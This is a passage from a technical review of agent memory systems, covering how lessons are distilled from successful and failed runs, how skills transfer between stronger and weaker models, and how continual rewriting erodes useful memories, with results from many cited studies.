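
The agent without memory scored 39.0%. ReasoningBank therefore solved about 14 more tasks by learning from successful runs, and another six when it also learned from failed ones. The gain from failed runs is small, was measured on one site with one model, and may be partly due to chance.

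AWM's decline makes sense, since an agent that copies a workflow from a failed run may fail in the same way. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) also found that the best source of memories depends on their form. On both models tested, shortened trajectories worked best when they came only from successful runs. Abstract principles worked best on DeepSeek-V3.2 when they came only from failed runs.

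### Four kinds of run

A single label for success or failure hides useful differences between runs. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, sort runs into four kinds and write different lessons, which they call tips, from each. Their examples come from online shopping:

| Kind of run | What the agent did | Tip |
|---|---|---|
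| Clean success | checked the cart, address and payment method, then paid | Check all prerequisites before checkout. |
| Inefficient success | removed the items from a cart one at a time | Empty the cart with a single call. |
| Recovery | got an error at checkout, added a payment method and tried again | On this error, add a payment method instead of simply retrying. |
| Failure | could not check out because no payment method was set up | Make sure a payment method exists before starting checkout. |

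The system can use correct outcome labels when a benchmark supplies them. Otherwise it infers the outcome from the agent's reasoning, such as remarks that something has gone wrong. This method will probably miss failures that the agent didn't notice.

### From step 15 back to step 3

Fang and colleagues point out that an agent's failure at step 15 may result from a bad decision at step 3. Suppose the agent assumes at step 3 that the user has a payment method, fills the cart over the next ten steps, and then has its order rejected. A distiller that uses only the rejection might produce advice to retry.

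In their system, a model traces the failure back through its causes. Here the immediate cause is the rejected order, the proximate cause is the decision to start checkout without checking, and the root cause is the untested assumption at step 3. The model then writes specific steps to prevent the root cause. It analyses recoveries, inefficiencies and clean successes in a similar way. For a recovery, for example, it identifies how the agent noticed the error and why the correction worked.

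Fang and colleagues don't measure how often this analysis finds the right step, but other studies suggest that the right step is hard to find. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a model that simply read the whole run identified the decisive step in only 2% to 4% of cases, while a method that first converted the run into a structured graph did so in 28% to 31%. On another benchmark, the method in *FALAT* (2026) found the step in 46.0% of automatically generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

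These scores may understate how useful the diagnoses are. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that even human labels of the decisive step are often ambiguous, and a diagnosis that is off by one step could still lead to the right tip. But many root causes in this kind of memory are probably wrong, and they are worded as confidently in the tips as the correct ones.

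### Tips for parts of a task

In trajectory-informed memory, a model can write tips for whole tasks or for subtasks. To name the artist most often recommended to a user on Spotify, for example, an agent has to find the right interfaces, log in, fetch several pages of recommendations, and count the artists. The model divides the run into these subtasks and writes two to four tips for each. A tip about logging in can later help with a task in the phone app, even though the two tasks have little else in common.

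Each stored tip has concrete steps, a trigger describing when to apply it, and the identifier and outcome of the run it came from. Some also have a negative example. The trigger for the payment-error tip is "When checkout or payment operations fail". Since the trigger appears in the prompt, the agent can check whether it fits the current situation.

As tips accumulate, the system merges them in three steps:

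1. A model rewrites the subtask descriptions without names or other details. "Get Venmo login credentials for user alice_smith" becomes "Retrieve service account credentials".
2. The system groups tips whose descriptions have similar vectors.
3. Within each group, a model removes duplicates, combines tips that complement each other, and settles contradictions. Tips from successful runs take precedence over tips from failed ones, and proven recoveries over untested ideas for prevention.

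Merging tips across apps could remove a condition that matters. If two apps return different numbers of results per page by default, a tip that is right for one may be wrong for the other. Preferring successful runs could also discard a correct warning, because a run can succeed despite a bad habit.

### Results on AppWorld

Fang and colleagues took tips from AppWorld's training and development tasks and tested them on new ones, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and distiller.

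| Tips | How the system selects them | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved (every variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Subtask | a model chooses | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Subtask | similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Whole task | similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Whole task | similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Whole task | similarity of at least 0.5, three closest tasks only | 66.7% | 48.2% |

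The gain was largest on the hardest scenarios, where the setup that did best on scenarios raised the success rate from 19.1% to 47.6%, or from 4 to 10 out of 21. Across all difficulty levels, the same setup solved about six more tasks out of 168. The tips may have made the agent more consistent across variants of a task, as Fang and colleagues suggest, but they report no repeated runs and compared the setups on the test tasks themselves.

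The choice of tips mattered as much as having them, since the agent did worse with one setup than with no memory. Tips also slightly hurt the agent on the easy training tasks, where it solved 94.4% with tips and all of them without.

None of these experiments leaves out the tips from failures or recoveries, so they don't show whether sorting runs into four kinds improved the results.

### A shared memory for many agents

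*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, September 2026) develops this system into a shared layer between agents and their storage. It generalises, groups and merges tips in the same way as the earlier system. Each merged tip keeps its trigger and source, along with a support count that accumulates evidence from successes and failures. The layer works with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The paper's AppWorld results are identical to those from March, so they add no evidence that merging helps.

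One retrieval option always includes the tips with the most support and adds those most relevant to the task. This is risky because a faulty rule can also have high support, as the one about paged results did in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* When Jayaram and colleagues corrected that rule, success on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

The follow-up also warns that an agent learning from every run will pick up mistakes from failed runs as readily as insights from successful ones. For future work, it proposes scoring each run before distilling it and treating successful recoveries as especially valuable.

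### Requiring more than one run

ReasoningBank can turn a single run into a lesson. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, set a higher standard. Their system groups summaries of similar situations, and a model writes "do" and "avoid" rules for each group under these conditions:

- A "do" rule needs at least two supporting runs.
- An "avoid" rule needs only one, provided that the failure involves something concrete.
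- Every rule must cite something observable, such as a tool call, an error state or a user's response.
- The outcome label never counts as evidence.
- The model may return no rules at all.

The ban on citing the label addresses the problem that one label covers many actions in a run. The model may take a "do" rule from the good early moves of a failed run, or an "avoid" rule from a wasted detour in a successful one. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a similar filter, which rejects any lesson the runs don't support and treats having no lessons as better than having mediocre ones. It doesn't set a minimum number of runs.

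Requiring a pattern to appear in at least two runs gives less protection against irrelevant habits in larger groups. If 30% of runs contain a habit that has no effect on the outcome, the chance that at least two runs contain it is about 22% in a group of three independent runs and 95% in a group of 14. Hwang and colleagues' groups on one benchmark averaged between 3 and 60 summaries, depending on the model. A careful model may still recognise that the habit had no effect, but the two-run minimum alone won't exclude it.

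Hwang and colleagues tested these rules with nine open models on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. The rules raised average scores by 2.9 points on ToolSandbox and 4.7 points on BFCL-v4. The improvement was statistically significant in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In one combination there was a statistically significant drop, with Ministral-3-8B's score on ToolSandbox falling from 63.1 to 53.9. Scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 changed by half a point or less.

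The rules also did better in most settings than memories that suggest the next tool based on past sequences of calls. On ToolSandbox, the stronger of these, H-EPM, needed 2.7 times as many model calls as an agent with no memory, while the rules added 3%. Even when the system suggested the correct next tool every time, agents failed many tasks, often because they gave up or used wrong arguments. Hwang and colleagues conclude that advice about a situation is more useful than a prescribed next step.

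A much simpler intervention did about as well, however. They told agents without memory not to give up before trying the available tools:

| ToolSandbox score | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.5 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| Instruction only | 59.4 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Rules only | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Rules and instruction | 67.1 | 67.5 | 64.0 |

The combination did best, so the rules contributed something beyond persistence. Whether the strict evidence requirements helped is less clear, because Hwang and colleagues did not test the rules without them. ExpeL, which has no minimum number of supporting runs, scored nearly as well on the two models they tried, with 55.2 against 55.6 on one and 59.9 against 62.0 on the other.

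### What failures add

Hwang and colleagues also compared rules from successful runs alone with rules from all runs. On ToolSandbox, adding failed runs raised the scores of six models and lowered those of three, for an average gain of about two points. Ministral-3-8B dropped the most, from 62.2 to 53.9. It had scored almost as well with rules from successes alone as without memory, so the failed runs seem to have caused its significant loss.

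*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports a more direct test, with GPT-5.5 as both agent and distiller. The agent had to search for suitable tools among hundreds and call them with the right arguments. A wrong call brought only a general failure message. The distiller looked for successes and failures within each run, without access to the correct answers, and recorded evidence and applicability conditions with every lesson. Each setting covered 720 tasks:

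| Memory | Required tools found | Relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Lessons from failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Lessons from successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely but not more accurately, while lessons from successes made it faster and more precise. With a memory of either kind of lesson, or of both combined, the agent gave significantly more correct answers than with no memory, but the differences between the three memories were not significant. The combined memory could also hold twice as many lessons as either of the others.

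This pattern fits what each kind of run can show. A successful run contains at least one sequence of actions that works, even if some of the actions were unnecessary. A failed run shows only that the sequence as a whole didn't work. If the agent had ten options at the decisive step and the distiller correctly identifies the bad one, nine are left. To say what to do instead, the distiller has to guess, as ACE's Reflector did on AppWorld when it saw only whether a task had passed.

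An agent can learn more from a failure when it also has evidence of the right action, such as a recovery, an informative error message or a successful attempt at the same task. In the payment example, the agent's recovery shows both the mistake and the remedy. Without such evidence, the safest lesson is usually a check ("make sure a payment method exists") rather than a ban on an action.

A mistaken "avoid" rule is also hard to correct in online memory. If an agent follows a mistaken rule to avoid a tool, it produces no further runs with that tool, and so no evidence that the rule is wrong. Hwang and colleagues built their memory offline, where this can't happen. In a system that keeps learning, though, the risk is a reason to be cautious about accepting an "avoid" rule from a single run.

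## Lessons given to weaker or different models

In most of the systems so far, the model that writes the lessons also uses them. It then makes little difference whether a lesson describes the task or corrects a habit of that model. The difference matters once a team replaces its model or shares one memory among several. Take the AppWorld rule about paged results, which failed because the agent guessed the page size wrong. A distiller could draw any of these lessons from that failure:

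| Lesson | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The interface returns five items per page unless the call sets a limit. | a fact about the environment |
| Set the limit yourself and continue until a page comes back empty. | a procedure |
| Don't assume that a page holds 20 items. | a remedy for one model's habit |

A lesson that states a fact should help any model that doesn't know it, and a lesson that describes a procedure should help any model that can carry it out. A lesson that corrects a mistake doesn't help a model that never makes that mistake, and it may get in the way.

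### How much memory a weak model can use

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram and colleagues describe a deployed system in which each model learns only from its own runs. The agent attempts AppWorld's training and development tasks, and after each run the same model writes one to three short lessons. The benchmark's result, not the model's own judgment, determines whether a lesson counts as coming from a success or a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 runs, and merging those that gave the same advice left 191.

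Merging reduces the 290 raw lessons to 191. Each lesson's support is the number of raw lessons it came from, so the total support is still 290. Of the 191 lessons, 144 have a support of one, and the other 47 combine the remaining 146 raw lessons. If the model overlooks a lesson while merging, the system keeps it unchanged.

Support counts how many times a lesson was derived separately, whereas an ExpeL vote records an opinion about the lesson. But these derivations are not fully independent, because one model wrote them all. If a model misjudges page limits in every app, it will write many lessons about them, and those lessons will have high support even if no other model needs them.

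Lessons with low support can still be useful. DeepSeek solved 89.3% of the test tasks with all 191 lessons, and 85.7% with only the 47 that had a support of at least two. When the model compressed its lessons into a list of 12, it solved 82.7%.

The next table shows the share of AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks that each model solved, with the number of lessons in brackets. Gemma's scores cover 164 of these tasks.

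| Model | No memory | All its lessons | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | not tested | 94.6% (12) |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | the same |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | the same |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | the same |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that a weak model needs less. For gpt-oss-120b, the best setting combined a core of lessons with a support of at least three and a few more lessons from tasks similar to the current one. This setting used 116,000 tokens per task, compared with 166,000 for the full set of lessons.

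The evidence for giving strong models all the lessons is fairly good. DeepSeek's score rose with each increase in the number of lessons, from 12 to 191, and the same pattern appeared in a different agent, IBM's CUGA. In CUGA, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 87.8% of tasks without memory, 88.4% with 29 lessons and 93.2% with all 164, averaged over two runs each.

The evidence for giving weak models fewer lessons is a gap of seven tasks on one model. That is only slightly more than the five tasks that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise, and they compared the settings on the test tasks themselves. A small core of lessons hurt Gemma, the second-weakest model, which doesn't fit the pattern. With ACE's whole playbook in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 54.8% of the tasks, though ACE's agent also uses a different prompt template.

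Since gpt-oss-120b wrote its own lessons, its full set may have done less well because many of them were poor, rather than because there were too many. Giving it DeepSeek's 191 lessons would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not include that test.

The lessons also didn't overcome all of the weak model's limitations. With the selected lessons, gpt-oss-120b's score on easy tasks rose from 66.7% to 82.5%, but it completed every variant of only two of the 21 hardest scenarios, up from one.

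Jayaram and colleagues concede that their system cannot detect when a lesson is out of date, contradicted or harmful. They contrast it with a memory feature from Anthropic that keeps the most recent value when entries conflict and prunes stale ones. They now consider a signal of correctness or recency the most important missing part, and would not run such a memory unattended without one. Recency alone would not have caught the rule about paged results, which was wrong from the start. It also would not show that a switch to a new model had made a remedy pointless, unless the memory recorded which model each lesson came from.

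### Writing rules from the gap between two models

*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, the teacher, to write rules for a weaker one, the student. The student attempts a training task. If it fails, the teacher attempts the same task. A curator, which is the teacher's model in another role, then compares the two runs and writes a rule of the form "When X, do Y", in which X must describe a type of situation rather than a particular file, cell or room. The curator also records the reason for the rule and the runs it came from, but the student sees only the rule's title and text.

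The student then retries the task with the new rule. If it fails again, the curator revises the rule, up to three times in all. A rule enters the list only after the student succeeds with it. Before editing the list, the curator can look up the runs behind earlier rules, so it can merge related lessons without losing the reasons for them.

Shi and colleagues tested two pairs of models on five benchmarks, with a separate list of rules for each benchmark. SearchQA has trivia questions with search results, DocVQA has questions about scanned documents, and LiveMath has multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics.

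| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B alone | With rules | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 68.1% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 9.3% | 24.3% | 38.2% | 49.3% |
| DocVQA | 86.9% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| LiveMath | 22.4% | 54.8% | 31.2% | 54.8% |
| ALFWorld | 30.6% | 86.6% | 59.7% | 96.3% |

The teacher was Qwen3.7-plus for the smaller student and ChatGPT-5.5 for the larger one, so the method also works when the two models come from different families. Each result comes from a single run, but most of the gains are too large to be noise.

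For the smaller student, Shi and colleagues also varied where the rules came from:

| Source of the rules | Average score | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 43.5% | 0 |
| Teacher's runs only | 58.3% | 80 |
| Both models' runs, no retries | 59.0% | 85 |
| Student's failures only | 60.1% | 96 |
| Student's failures, with retries | 62.1% | not reported |
| Both models' runs, with retries (full method) | 66.8% | 38 |

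Without retries, the student did about as well with rules from its own failures alone as with rules that also drew on the teacher's run. The teacher's run became useful once retries let the curator see whether the student could follow the advice, since a rule that a strong model can use may not change what a weaker one does.

However, a successful retry is limited evidence that a rule works. Shi and colleagues don't retry the task without the rule, so some second attempts may have succeeded by luck. Luo and colleagues add that a retry tests only the failure that prompted the rule, and that trying a similar task could show whether the rule causes unnecessary steps or excludes a valid alternative.

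The gain on LiveMath is the most likely to be due to luck. The teacher solved only 10% of the training problems that the student had failed, and every rule the system accepted came from a problem that both had failed. One of the four final rules concerns test-taking rather than mathematics. Under this rule, if a question asks for the strongest provable statement and one option claims that a stronger result exists, the student should choose that option. The rule may reflect a real pattern in how the questions were built, and it could account for much of the gain.

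SKILL-KD does not test its rules on a third model. Each list of rules went only to the student whose retries had shaped it, so the results show that rules can be fitted to a model but leave open whether they work for others.

### Moving finished lessons to another model

The best direct test comes from Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*. They had models develop skills, which are sets of instructions for one kind of task, and kept a change only if it improved the score on validation tasks. They then put the finished skills into other models' prompts. The table shows the results on SpreadsheetBench, averaged over three runs of the whole process:

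| Model using the skills | No skills | Its own | From Qwen-3.5-4B | From Qwen-3.6-27B | From Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | – | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 33.6% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 81.7% | 40.6% | – | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 68.0% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 76.6% | 18.1% | 63.4% | – |

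The smallest model's skills helped it a little, did almost nothing for two other models, and reduced Gemini's successes by almost two thirds. Tang and colleagues examined the errors and found that the skills were remedies for a small model's weaknesses. The skills prescribed single-line Python commands, which helped the 4-billion-parameter model avoid crashes but kept Gemini from writing one complete script. They also split the diagnosis into many small checks, which used up Gemini's limited number of steps.

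The same small model's skills for LiveMath raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Every transferred skill raised the receiving model's score there by more than 20 points, which Tang and colleagues attribute to general procedures in the skills. Some of the skills may also have captured the regularity in the answer options that SKILL-KD's curator found, which would help any model equally.

A model can also write good lessons that it cannot follow. On OfficeQA, which requires finding figures in long government documents, the small model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model tended to lose track of the search instructions in the long text and return to its usual way of reading.

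Skills that suit a strong model can fail with a weak one for a similar reason. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested published skill packages, including Anthropic's for spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 gained 4 to 8.5 points from them, but weaker models did worse with the skill than without it in six of eight tests. The strong model made checks that weren't in the skill, such as reopening a workbook to inspect the edited cells, and the weaker ones skipped them.

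Lan and colleagues then had a model compare strong and weak runs and write the missing steps into the skill. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4.1-mini solved 15.5% of the tasks without a skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the repaired one. GPT-5.4 also improved, from 67.5% with the original to 76.5% with the version repaired for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version repaired for GPT-5.4-mini. Explicit checks probably help a strong model that otherwise performs them only some of the time. But Lan and colleagues did not repair the skill for GPT-5.4 itself, and the repairs drew on training tasks from the same benchmark, so part of GPT-5.4's gain may come from extra information about the tasks.

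Lessons from another model usually help when the two models are closer in ability, though often less than a model's own lessons do. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills developed by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the scores of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2, one of the six, scored 65.0% with those skills and 69.8% with its own. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes the same pattern after GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash exchanged skills.

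Models don't always do best with lessons from their own runs. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model playbooks for customer service. On airline tasks, it scored 21.3% without a playbook, 33.1% with one from its own runs, 37.5% with one from a smaller model's runs and 23.1% with one from a larger model's. On retail tasks, the larger model's playbook gave slightly better results than the Qwen model's own, and the smaller model's gave the worst of the three. These comparisons are exploratory. Lin and colleagues formally tested 135 combinations of playbook, model and domain, and only one showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

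### Facts, procedures and remedies

These studies moved whole lists of lessons between models, rather than moving single lessons and sorting them by content, so they give only indirect evidence of which lessons transfer. The rules that Shi and colleagues print for the smaller student give some idea of how mixed such a list is. Most of the 24 rules for SearchQA and DocVQA concern how to interpret the questions or the required answer format, such as keeping middle initials or converting Roman numerals. Even a stronger model could not work out these facts about the test by reasoning, so the rules should transfer well to other models, though not to other uses.

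The four ALFWorld rules are procedures. One is the correct lesson from the mug and the desk lamp, which is to pick up the object, then go to the lamp and use it. Two DocVQA rules, about distinguishing similar letters and handwritten digits, look more like fixes for a small model's reading errors.

Procedures seem to transfer if the receiving model can carry them out and the text includes the steps that model would otherwise skip. It is hard to predict how much detail a model needs. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared concise, moderate and detailed versions of the same principles for ALFWorld. Of four Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter one did best with the moderate version and the two largest with the detailed one. The 8-billion-parameter model did best without any of the versions, at 32.1%, because the advice disrupted short action sequences that already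 worked. It reached 57.9% after a search rewrote the skills to suit it. Poor results with a borrowed lesson therefore don't prove that its content is wrong.

Remedies transfer worst, as Gemini's spreadsheet results show. They are also the hardest to recognise, because a distiller given only one model's runs cannot distinguish that model's habits from what the task requires. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as τ = f(s, b), where s is the structure of the task and b is the model's own bias. Comparing runs by different models on the same task should reveal s, because s stays the same across the runs while b differs.

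Chang and colleagues' results with older Qwen2.5 models support this only in part. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% without memory, 50.6% with lessons from a 32-billion-parameter model, 60.0% with its own lessons, and 67.0% with lessons from comparing the two models. But averaged over four benchmarks, comparing several attempts by the small model alone raised its score from 57.1% to 67.5%, and including the larger model added only another 4.1 points. Each model also receives only the lessons from comparisons in which it took part, so the lessons may still be tailored to that model.

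*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger benefit from mixing sources. Skills developed from several models' runs scored 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model. Either greater variety in the runs or the removal of one model's habits could explain this. Still, a lesson supported by runs from several models is less likely to be a fix that only one model needs. A support count could record this if it included the number of models as well as the number of runs.

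## What repeated rewriting does to useful lessons

In many systems, a model revises the stored lessons each time the agent takes in new runs. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built ACE) tested how these revisions affect lessons that were useful at first. In most of their experiments, the model worked from successful runs or correct solutions, so bad runs can't explain any faults in the lessons it wrote.

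### Three schedules for the same runs

The study compares three ways of distilling a fixed set of runs. In the one-pass condition, the model reads all the runs and writes the memory in a single step. In the grouped condition, it does this separately for each type of task and puts the results side by side. In the streamed condition, the runs arrive in batches, and the model updates its memory after each one, as a deployed agent would have to. At test time the agent has the whole memory in its prompt, so retrieval errors cannot affect the results.

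On ALFWorld, agents using streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents using memories written in one pass. Grouped memories did better than one-pass memories, and streaming lowered scores more when a batch mixed several types of task. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it trains on new ones. Mixing old and new tasks usually protects a network from forgetting, but here mixing task types made the lessons worse.

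### Puzzles with known families

The household tasks don't show why a lesson went wrong, so the group built ARC-AGI Stream. Its generator makes coloured-grid puzzles from two parts. A family determines which objects in the grid matter, and a skill determines what happens to them, such as recolouring, shifting or hollowing them out. There are seven skills and six families:

- objects of a certain colour
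- the largest object
- objects with the most common shape
- objects inside a hollow frame
- all objects or none, depending on the colour of the top-left cell
- objects in one half of a two-panel grid

The agent writes a Python program to solve each puzzle. The researchers can check whether a lesson mixes up families and can give the distiller correct programs to learn from.

### Nineteen problems that GPT-5.4 had already solved

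The clearest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model received the correct solution to one puzzle at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19 with its memory, or 52.6%, even though it had written that memory from the answers to these same puzzles. When it distilled all 19 solutions in one update, it stayed at or near 100%, even after 50 rounds. (The abstract has GPT-5.4 failing on 54% of the puzzles, but in the body of the paper about 54% is its success rate.)

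This result came from a single run. In the revised paper's ten repeats, one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and streamed memory 55.8%, a gap of 14 points instead of more than 40. The 100% starting point was also probably too high. A puzzle that the model solves only half the time can enter the set after one lucky attempt, and a later failure then looks like forgetting.

A larger test mostly avoids this problem. It used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory:

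| Memory | Average success | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Streamed, one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Streamed, ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first round barely changed the average, but it made the results more uneven. GPT-5.4 solved 22 of the puzzles about 83% of the time and never solved the other 11. Its lessons apparently led it to use only methods that worked on some puzzles and could not solve the rest. After ten rounds, its success rate had fallen to about 64% even on the puzzles it could still solve. The total loss of 20 points is about four times the variation between runs, which makes it stronger evidence of harm than the results on the original 19 puzzles.

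### Scores that rise and then fall

In other environments, lessons often helped at first and then lost their value. On ScienceWorld, with updates after every four runs, the score peaked around the 20th step and fell until the 100th, in some cases below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, workflows distilled by AWM's method scored 0.64 when they came from 8 runs and 0.20 when they came from 128, no better than having no memory.

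Performance declined even when the starting memory was good. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful runs into ten lessons, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. An agent driven by Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without memory. Part of this loss may come from using a weaker model for the updates. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single step, a case of context collapse, and the number of tasks the agent solved fell from 37 to 24.

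The revised paper also tests stronger models as agents that manage their own memory. Each worked in OpenCode, a coding tool, with its maximum reasoning budget and the freedom to inspect, revise and delete lessons. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles they solved:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
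| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models finished below their best score, but some decline is expected. The best of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one, so the last score would usually be lower even if the memory had stopped changing. Chance could explain most of a drop of five or six puzzles, but it does not easily explain the drops of 11 for GLM and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved four more puzzles at the end than it did without memory, GLM solved the same number, and the other two each solved five fewer.

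The same caution applies to a comparison of seven memory systems, including ACE, AWM and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Every system declined in at least one setting, by up to 50 points, but the measure was again the peak score minus the final score, which cannot show an improvement.

Independent studies have found similar curves. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) reports that most memory methods raised average accuracy over a stream of tasks, but few improved steadily and many declined after a strong start. A memory can therefore help on average even after losing some of its early benefit. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work through 450 coding tasks with AWM or ReasoningBank. Both memories helped at first, but later the agent did worse with them than without any memory, on the earliest tasks as well as on unseen ones.

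AWM and ReasoningBank don't routinely rewrite old lessons, so a memory can also become less useful just by growing. After 400 tasks, AWM had 270 entries and ReasoningBank had 665. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones, or that the agent keeps retrieving misleading ones.

A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), attributes the decline that Zhang and colleagues found to the amount of text written, not to any single bad entry. But one of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that a single entry can matter a great deal. They removed one of eight WebShop workflows, an instruction to keep turning to the next page of results until something suitable appeared, with no definition of "suitable". GPT-5.4-mini then solved 14 of 50 tasks, up from 7, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. Two further passes over the training runs left the harmful workflow unchanged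 and added eight others, mostly versions of the old ones for particular kinds of product.

Long prompts are probably not the main cause either. When the group padded the puzzle prompts with irrelevant problems, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, accuracy fell by less than four points. This test doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy, but the eroded ALFWorld memory had only 38 entries, far too little text for length to explain its failure.

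### Merging runs that don't belong together

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways lessons go wrong. The first is misgrouping. To draw a lesson from several runs, a model must first decide which runs have something in common, and it can get this wrong.

In one streamed run, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson for puzzles in which the solver keeps only the objects inside a frame. The lesson also includes instructions to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the centre of the inner object with the outer object's colour. The shape comparison comes from one puzzle family and the coloured mark from another, and none of the six families combines them with a frame.

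Misgrouping can also leave the memory with a single lesson that the model applies where it doesn't fit. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families, and its memory ended with one entry, about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. The model then attempted a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Its program was right on all ten test grids without memory and wrong on all ten with it. The program written with memory treated the coloured shape as a frame and erased the objects that should have stayed.

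The model can tell the six puzzle families apart. When it could choose what to store, it eventually kept raw examples of all six, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. It often merged different families when it had to consolidate eight new examples at every step.

Failed runs can add lessons about puzzle families that don't exist. In another run, GPT-5.4's input also included failed programs, several of which erased the leftmost cell of a row. It treated this recurring mistake as a deliberate rule. Two of its final five lessons described letter-like shapes whose strokes must be shifted, but no puzzle in the set works that way.

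### Losing the conditions

The second mechanism, which the study calls interference, removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a ScienceWorld memory, one lesson recommends a lighter, fire source or oven for changing the state of a substance, which is good advice for boiling water but not for freezing it. The lesson presumably came from heating tasks, but it is worded to cover any change of state.

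ExpeL's voting did not prevent this. The group ran ExpeL's method on ALFWorld for 200 updates and followed the rule with the most votes:

| Update | Votes | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | To examine one object with another, find both and then use the second, for example by switching on the lamp. |
| 80 | 46 | Choose the simplest action that advances the current subgoal. |
| 200 | 99 | Choose actions that directly advance the current subgoal, and check prerequisites first. |

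The first version is close to the correct lesson from the mug and the desk lamp. The last would fit almost any task and contains nothing specific to this one. The rule kept its votes through each edit, so the vague version still has the votes given to the useful one.

Rewriting can also remove the condition from a lesson but keep the concrete advice. In the eroded ALFWorld memory, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp. That helps only in lamp tasks, which made up 8 of the 48 test tasks. The memory had also lost the useful lesson that an agent can cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it inside the fridge or sink.

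To measure interference, the researchers gave a model 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence. The model distilled each task either separately or together with all the earlier ones. The joint memory finished 203 points behind the separate memories, or about 14 points per task if that figure is a sum over the sequence. A judge model found about five times as many overgeneralised lessons in the joint memory and 20 times as many useless ones. If those counts are totals, they exaggerate the difference, because a memory covering 15 tasks naturally has more entries than a memory covering one.

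### Learning from too narrow a stream

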